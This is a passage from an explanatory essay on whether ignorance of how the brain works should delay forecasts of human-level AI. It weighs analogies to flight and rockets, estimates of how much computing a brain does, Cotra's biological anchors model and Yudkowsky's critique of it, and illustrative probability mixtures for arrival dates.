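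Since then, the brake has described neuroscience fairly well but AI badly. Neuroscientists have far more data than in 2011, and much of it has revealed new complications, such as the chemical signals that bypass the worm's wiring. Allen also applied the brake to building a mind from scratch, where he saw no sign of rapid improvement, but within fifteen years engineers had built programs from scratch that could hold a conversation and write software. He may still be right that human-level AI won't arrive by 2045, but slow progress in neuroscience probably won't be the reason.

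### Rodney Brooks's rocket

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on neuroscience. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, he compares current AI to aeroplanes and human-level AI to the Moon. Aeroplanes changed the world, but nobody could have reached the Moon by improving them, because that required rockets, which work on different principles. He argues that we can't estimate how hard human-level AI will be to build because we don't know what technology it will need.

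He adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is either. Among planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter, and so is the speed that a rocket needs to reach orbit. The amount of fuel rises much faster:

fuelled mass / empty mass = e^(speed needed / exhaust speed)

If this ratio is 10 on Earth, it would be 10², or 100, on a planet twice as wide. Chemical rockets might never get anyone into orbit there. Brooks says that two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon.

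The same formula shows a weakness in Brooks's conclusion. On a planet half as wide as Earth, the ratio would be the square root of 10, or about 3, and rockets would be easy. Somebody who doesn't know the size of the planet has to allow for both cases. Likewise, if we really can't estimate how difficult human-level AI is, we can't know that the difficulty is enormous. Brooks considers only the larger planets and concludes that human-level AI will be out of reach "for a long, long time". In surveys, his dates are ten or twenty times further off than those of the next most pessimistic person.

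The analogy also provides no evidence for his claim that current methods won't get there even after a century of improvement. He admits that he looked for an analogy to fit a view he already held. One reader replied that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty, while researchers will build many useful partial machines on the way to human-level AI. Each of those machines gives them a chance to learn how much is missing, which a person looking at the Moon in 1826 didn't have.

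### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo uses flight to argue the opposite. He imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who lists everything engineers can't explain about birds, such as how they soar without flapping and how they steer. These were real mysteries, but the sceptic would have been wrong to conclude from them that flying machines were far away.

Kokotajlo's main point is about evidence. Suppose that a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough for very powerful AI. Evolution would still have produced the complicated brain we have, for several reasons:

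- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth much harder.
- A childhood ten times longer would give an animal many more chances to die before it had offspring.
- Evolution tests millions of animals over millions of generations anyway, so clever shortcuts cost it little.
- An animal without instincts might be very capable and still not bother to reproduce.

So we should expect to see a complicated, mysterious brain whether powerful AI is easy or hard to build. In the odds formula, such evidence has a strength of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Kokotajlo, a little more cautiously, calls it "almost zero evidence". Some simple brains would have been evidence that AI is easy to build, so finding a complicated one should count slightly against that.

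Kokotajlo also proposes a better way to forecast flight. Birds need muscles that are powerful for their weight, so a forecaster could have watched for the year when engines matched bird muscle's power-to-weight ratio. His assistant collected figures for old engines, and powered flight did arrive at about the time they reached that ratio. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wright brothers' insights determined who flew first, but not in which decade. For AI, he suggests watching for networks as large as the brain that train for as long as a human lifetime.

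### Is flight a fair comparison?

Flight had a much clearer goal than human-level AI. Anyone watching the Wright brothers in December 1903 could see whether their machine had left the ground under its own power, but people disagree about whether today's AI systems already count as human-level.

Engineers also had a usable theory of lift. They could measure the lift and drag of a small wing in a wind tunnel and calculate how much power a full-sized machine would need to stay level:

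power = weight × speed / (lift / drag)

The Wrights' aeroplane weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, flew at about 13 metres per second through the air, and had roughly eight times as much lift as drag. It therefore needed 340 × 9.8 × 13 / 8, or about 5,400 watts (7 horsepower). Their engine gave about 12 horsepower, and the propellers turned perhaps two-thirds of that into useful thrust, leaving a small margin. AI developers can predict how much better a larger network will be at guessing the next word in a text, but they have no similar formula for how large it must be to run a company.

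The formula also shows that flight did not physically require matching bird muscle, because a slower machine with better wings needs less power. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled an extremely light aircraft across the English Channel on less than half a horsepower. Design and engine power can therefore each make up for shortcomings in the other. If AI works the same way, a network the size of the brain might be larger than necessary or much too small.

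These differences make the comparison less useful for setting a date, but they don't support the claim that engineers must understand the brain. The Wrights' theory was about wings and air, and they could use it without fully understanding how birds fly. Researchers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight. Kokotajlo himself calls the example weak evidence and wants a proper study of inventions that have a counterpart in nature. That study should include disappointing cases, such as robot hands, which still can't match human ones.

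A bigger problem is that an aeroplane does only one of the things a bird does. It can't land on a branch or repair its own wing. Kokotajlo was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a machine could do that while remaining worse than people at many tasks. Human-level AI can't arrive until the last of its many abilities has been developed, and any of them might depend on something we don't yet know. His argument is therefore weaker for human-level AI than for transformative AI.

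### Learning without an explanation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a different reason why building intelligence may be easier than explaining a brain. An adult's brain contains a way of learning, everything the person has learned, and a large collection of instincts. Explaining the whole brain requires explaining all three, but an engineer may need to build only the way of learning, because the machine can then acquire the rest from experience.

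He also distinguishes what a circuit does from how it does it. A small cluster of neurons in a crab's stomach produces a steady rhythm for grinding food. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades and still struggle to explain exactly how the cells keep time. A programmer can produce a steady rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes expects that the useful jobs done by the human cortex also have messy mechanisms, but that people can understand what those jobs are and program them in their own way.

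This argument is strongest for learned skills, such as chess or law, because evolution can't have prepared a separate circuit for each. It is weaker for abilities that depend on instinct, such as reading other people's intentions. Byrnes expects brain-like AI within a few decades, but he calls this a barely justified gut feeling and knows that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. Nobody has yet identified the cortex's learning method, if it has a single one, so we can't check that it is simple.

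Today's AI systems are better evidence, because they already exist. Engineers write a fairly short training program, which adjusts billions of connection strengths until the network gets better at its task. The program usually uses backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and changes it accordingly. The brain probably learns in some other way. Without understanding the brain, engineers have built systems that can converse, translate and program. They can't explain what most of the connections in these systems do, any more than neuroscientists can for a brain.

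That refutes the claim that building any intellectual ability into a machine requires explaining how neurons produce thought, but it doesn't show that the same methods will produce the missing abilities. Those may require a fundamental breakthrough, as about half the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought, but it needn't come from neuroscience.

Someone who still wants to argue from the brain has to be more specific. Kokotajlo says they should name a property of the brain, show that powerful AI needs it, and show that engineers won't find it soon after they have large enough networks. His best example is learning from little data. A person can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while AI systems typically need far more practice. The argument would go like this:

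1. Important jobs such as managing a company or leading an army offer few chances to practise, and mistakes are expensive.
2. A machine that learns slowly would therefore fail at them, or learn so late that the world had changed.
3. Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the trend continues, even networks many times larger will need more than people do.
4. Researchers have looked for a better method for decades without finding one that matches people, so they may need decades more.

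Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument but doesn't accept it, partly because he made up some of the claims as plausible examples and hadn't checked them. He also points out that a sceptic in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's efficiency or its sense of balance. Aeroplanes didn't need the efficiency, and inventors solved the problem of control within a few years. But researchers can test this argument, unlike a general appeal to the brain's mysteries, by measuring how much data new systems need to learn an unfamiliar job.

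## Converting ignorance about the brain into a range of dates

Engineers may be able to build human-level AI without knowing how the brain thinks, but they would still like to know how powerful a computer they need. One way to get a range of dates is to estimate a range for how much computing a brain does and forecast when computers will do as much. Another is to estimate the probability that human-level AI has to wait for neuroscience, forecast dates for both cases, and weight them by their probabilities.

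### How much computing a brain does

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP per second measures a computer's speed, and total FLOP measures the size of a job such as training an AI system.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated how much computing it takes to do the job of the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, and scaled that up to the whole brain. He got about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky (2021) grants in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec was nearly right about the supercomputers. Human-level AI didn't arrive with them, however. Yudkowsky treats 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, but Moravec also wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028.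 In 2001 Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure.

Estimates also depend on how much biological detail a computer has to reproduce. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model in which neurons simply send each other electrical spikes needs about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Adding the electrical behaviour inside each neuron raises the estimate to 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10²⁵.

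Those figures are for copying a brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how fast a computer must be to do any task a brain can do, if somebody had the right software. The simplest version of his main method counts signals between neurons. As Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each carries roughly one spike a second, and a spike may be worth about one FLOP:

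10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

Every number in that product is uncertain. With a tenth as many synapses and a tenth as many spikes, the answer is 10¹³. If each spike takes 100 FLOP to imitate, the answer is 10¹⁷. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough.

Physics gives a rough ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a brain uses about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than this many bits per second:

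20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP per second.

The true requirement could also be lower than 10¹³, because it is easier to show that a given speed is enough than to show that nothing slower would work. Yudkowsky is confident that human-level AI could run on less computing than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps in sequence each second. Slow parts working in parallel can't always do the work of a fast chip, even though the chip can imitate them. However, Carlsmith warns that the experts he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

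Simulating a brain requires memory as well as speed. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he couldn't store the strengths of all the synapses, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Instead, his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

### From operations to years

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so Carlsmith's range implies that a brain performs 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP while a person grows up and learns a profession. If a machine learned as efficiently as a person, training it might take about that much computing.

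The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). To convert that into years, we need to know how fast the largest training runs are growing:

years = orders of magnitude / log₁₀(growth per year)

| Growth of the largest training runs | One order of magnitude | Four orders (10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) | Eight orders (10¹³ to 10²¹) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
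| Fivefold every year | 1.4 years | 5.7 years | 11 years |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 27 years | 53 years |

A neuroscientist who narrowed the range from four orders of magnitude to two would remove about three years of uncertainty at the fast rate and 13 at the slow one. Knowing which rate will hold would remove more uncertainty, and the rate depends on chip factories and investors.

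The fast rate can't last long, because much of it comes from spending more money. Suppose the largest training run costs $500 million, and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years. After 5.7 years of growing fivefold each year, the largest run would use 10,000 times as much computing and cost about $1 trillion. Anyone who uses the fast rate to forecast a distant milestone has to explain who would pay for runs that large.

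Training runs have already passed the lifetime estimate, though. As of September 2025, the largest run for which the research organization Epoch AI had published an estimate was that of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI put it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times the top of the range and 500 times its middle. If Carlsmith's range is right, developers already have enough computing power to train a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, but they lack the method.

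Grok 4's training doesn't show that the range is wrong, because nobody claims that the model learned the way a person does. The calculation also leaves out what evolution contributed to the brain a baby starts with. The training doesn't show that human-level AI is close either, since a threshold for efficient learners is a poor guide to how much training an inefficient one needs.

### Cotra's biological anchors

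In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include both the inefficiency of current methods and the contribution of evolution. She was forecasting transformative AI, on the scale of the industrial revolution. Her model treats computing as the key bottleneck in AI progress, as Epoch AI explains. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and multiply by ten in case artificial designs are less efficient than natural ones.
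2. Estimate the total FLOP needed to train a neural network that runs at this speed, using the methods of 2020.
3. Lower that total each year as methods improve. Cotra assumed it would halve every two to three years.
4. Find the year in which somebody could afford the training and would be willing to pay for it.

The second step is the hardest. It depends partly on how long a machine must wait to find out whether it did well. Somebody playing a slot machine knows in a second, while somebody starting a company may not know for ten years. Cotra considered waits of minutes, hours and years, and each increase multiplied the amount of training needed by about a thousand.

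She also used three comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One was the computing that a brain does as a person grows up, close to the lifetime figure above. Another treated the genome as if it were the thing being trained. The largest was all the computing done by every animal with neurons since they first evolved:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

(The average animal in this sum is a tiny worm, because tiny worms vastly outnumber everything else.)

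The weights below are Cotra's, as Alexander reports them. The last two columns start from GPT-3's training run, which took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and assume that "effective" computing grows at a constant rate. Effective computing counts both larger training runs and better methods. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate in the early 2020s was about 10.7-fold.

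| Training compared with | FLOP, using 2020 methods | Cotra's weight | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% | 2022 | 2021 |
| Brain-sized network, results within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% | 2033 | 2027 |
| Brain-sized network, results within hours | 10³³ | 30% | 2038 | 2030 |
| The genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, results after years | 10³⁶ | 15% | 2043 | 2033 |
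| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures are too low.

The largest figure in this table is 100 quadrillion times the smallest, yet their dates are only 30 years apart at the slower growth rate and 16 at the faster one. Exponential growth in effective computing turns great ignorance about the brain into a fairly modest range of dates, but only while such rapid growth lasts. If effective computing doubled every two years instead, the same increase would take 113 years.

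Cotra's own dates were later than the table's. She gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She spread each estimate over many orders of magnitude and expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, eventually reaching a limit of about 1% of national income.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is useless. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that we fail to notice only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they burn sugar.

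In his view, the date depends on three things:

- how much computing is available
- how much people know about building minds
- how much computing it takes at each level of knowledge

Only the first of the three appears on a graph. Moravec extrapolated it correctly but learned nothing about the date, because he didn't know the other two. Yudkowsky also objected that a wide range doesn't fix an estimate of the wrong quantity. He noted that Cotra's median was almost exactly 30 years away, the same distance that the writer Charles Platt had said AI forecasts always give.

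Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the model but still finds it useful for limiting the plausible dates. If brute-force training would work, and somebody could afford it by 2060, then a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky argues that this limit holds only if brute-force training would work at all, which he doubts. He also thinks Cotra's dates are too late. In his dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy complains that he can't easily use the same model to say both things. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this, but says that the model is uninformative and that he has other reasons for expecting AI sooner.

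The comparison with watts goes too far. Using more computing in training runs has reliably improved AI systems since 2020, whereas more electricity doesn't by itself make a computer's programs more capable. Computing is therefore a sensible thing to measure. But this doesn't show that human-level AI becomes possible at the amount of computing in a brain, or in all of evolution, so Yudkowsky's objection still stands on that point.

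### How the forecast has aged

Cotra changed her dates within two years. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her median had moved twelve years earlier in two years, a drift of −6. In 2020 she had given only 15% by 2036, so in the odds formula for new evidence, she had learned something with a strength of about 3:

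(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05

None of her main reasons came from neuroscience. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, since it could then produce the rest. That kind of AI might not need training on tasks that take a long time to judge. AI had also progressed faster than forecasters expected, and she found that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020. Part of the twelve years comes from the first reason, which made the milestone she was predicting easier to reach.

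By 2026 there was enough data to check the model's other assumptions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) finds that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about methods. She assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Her main source had measured progress on an old image-recognition test, where the computing needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She used a slower rate because she thought methods for a harder goal would be harder to improve. Later research found that progress is faster at the frontier, where developers have more left to improve.

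Tom Davidson published a new version of the model in 2023 that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into that version in 2025, the median became 2030.

Alexander also tried replacing the whole collection of biological guesses with the one he found most plausible, which assumes a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. This hardly changed the result of the forecast, the best known of those based on the brain, whereas correcting one engineering number moved its date by more than a decade.

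Nobody has yet built the machine, so we can't tell whether the model's 2030 date is right, or which of the six training estimates is closest, if any. Alexander says that the date matches current opinion, but current opinion could also be wrong, and as a co-author of *AI 2027* he already expected early dates. Cotra's model was overconfident, however, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. One cause, which the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had identified in advance, was that the model used fixed values for the rates of progress when it should have given them ranges too.

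Yudkowsky's record is mixed as well. He expected researchers to find a new approach long before 2050, and suspected that enlarging the language models of 2021 would soon stop helping. Alexander sees no new approach so far, and finds that larger training runs have kept producing better results. But one of Yudkowsky's arguments looks better now than it did in 2021. He argued that 2050 was too late an estimate because either current methods would succeed early or researchers would replace them.

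### Mixing two possibilities

All of these calculations assume that enough computing, with suitable training, will produce human-level AI. A mixture also allows for the possibility that some necessary ability will have to wait until neuroscientists explain it.

Suppose we give an 80% chance to the engineering case, in which AI developers can succeed without neuroscience, and a 20% chance to the neuroscience case, in which they can't. In the engineering case the median wait is 12 years, and in the neuroscience case it is 60. These numbers are only illustrative. If the chance of success in each case stays the same from year to year, then:

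P(longer than t years) = 0.8 × 2^(−t/12) + 0.2 × 2^(−t/60)

The table shows how many years it takes for the chance of human-level AI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, for this mixture and three others.

| Chance of the neuroscience case | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.8 years | 12 years | 40 years |
| 10% | 2.0 years | 13 years | 52 years |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 15 years | 72 years |
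| 50% | 3.1 years | 24 years | 139 years |

Giving the neuroscience case a 20% chance moves the median by three years, the late end by 32 years and the early end by less than five months. Someone who argues from ignorance of the brain that human-level AI won't arrive for 60 years needs to give that case a much higher chance, since even 50% puts the median only 24 years away.

The late end of the range depends almost entirely on the median wait in the neuroscience case, which is the number we know least about. Raising that wait from 60 years to 200 moves the overall median only from 15 years to 16, but it moves the 90% point from 72 years to 200. A forecaster can therefore state the overall median with some confidence but should treat the late end as little better than a guess.

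Assuming a constant yearly chance of a neuroscience breakthrough is also unrealistic, because it allows one next year. If no breakthrough were possible for the first 20 years, the overall median would be 17 years, which is still far closer to 12 than to 60.

The weights should change as time passes. After 30 more years without human-level AI, the two cases would be equally likely:

0.8 × 2^(−30/12) = 0.2 × 2^(−30/60) = 0.14

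A person who started at 80% for engineering and still held that number in 2056 would have learned nothing from three decades of failure.

The 12 years in this example is a forecast for the engineering case alone. But the researchers surveyed in December 2024 already knew that neuroscientists can't explain the brain, so their median date of 2042 presumably allows for that. Mixing a further 20% into their forecast would count the same doubt twice, unless we think they overlooked the problem.

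### How far to widen the early side

So far the mixture has only extended the range at the late end. But if we don't understand how the brain works, we also can't rule out that its method is simpler than it looks. Being less sure doesn't automatically mean expecting a later date. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a forecaster whose median date for human-level AI is 50,000 years away. That forecast implies about 99% confidence that nobody will build the machine in the next thousand years, which is a very bold claim, even though spreading the probability over such a long period sounds humble.

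There are two reasons to take a simple method seriously. First, the human genome holds about 750 million bytes, much of it for building kidneys and other organs, while the brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. The genome is too small to specify every connection, so the instructions for growing a brain that learns are probably far shorter than a full description of the adult one. Second, the very simple fly-brain model succeeded.

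*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* considers what would happen if developers built an AI modelled on how the brain learns. The relevant compute estimate might then be Cotra's lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost about $10 million at 2020 prices. Developers wouldn't have to wait for bigger computers. Once somebody found the method, many companies could afford to try it, and the remaining delay could be short.

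However, a short recipe can be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the one for the brain. Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5%.

We can add this possibility to the mixture as a shortcut case with a median wait of four years. If we give engineering a 60% weight, neuroscience 20% and the shortcut 20%, the chance of human-level AI reaches 10% after 1.5 years, 50% after 12 years and 90% after 70 years. The shortcut cancels the three-year delay in the median but removes almost none of the extra time at the late end. If the shortcut gets only 10%, the median is 14 years. The early end barely moves with either weight, because a wait can't be shorter than zero and the engineering case already allowed for arrival within two years.

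These extra cases deserve less weight because engineers have built today's AI systems without an explanation of the brain. Someone in 2015, before these systems existed, might have given the engineering and neuroscience cases equal chances. If this success was four times as likely in the engineering case as in the neuroscience case, the chance of the neuroscience case falls from 50% to 20%. In the table, this lowers the median from 24 years to 15 and the 90% point from 139 years to 72. The factor of four is a guess, and it would be smaller for a reader who thinks the missing abilities are quite unlike the ones already achieved.

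The same systems also make the earliest dates less likely. Training runs have already passed the lifetime figure without producing human-level AI, so a shortcut would need a new method as well as a large computer. Tests should reveal such a method before it has large effects. For example, a system might learn an unfamiliar job with about as much practice as a person needs. Until one does, a forecaster has less reason to give the shortcut a 20% chance, but if one does, the forecaster should immediately treat the early dates as much more likely.
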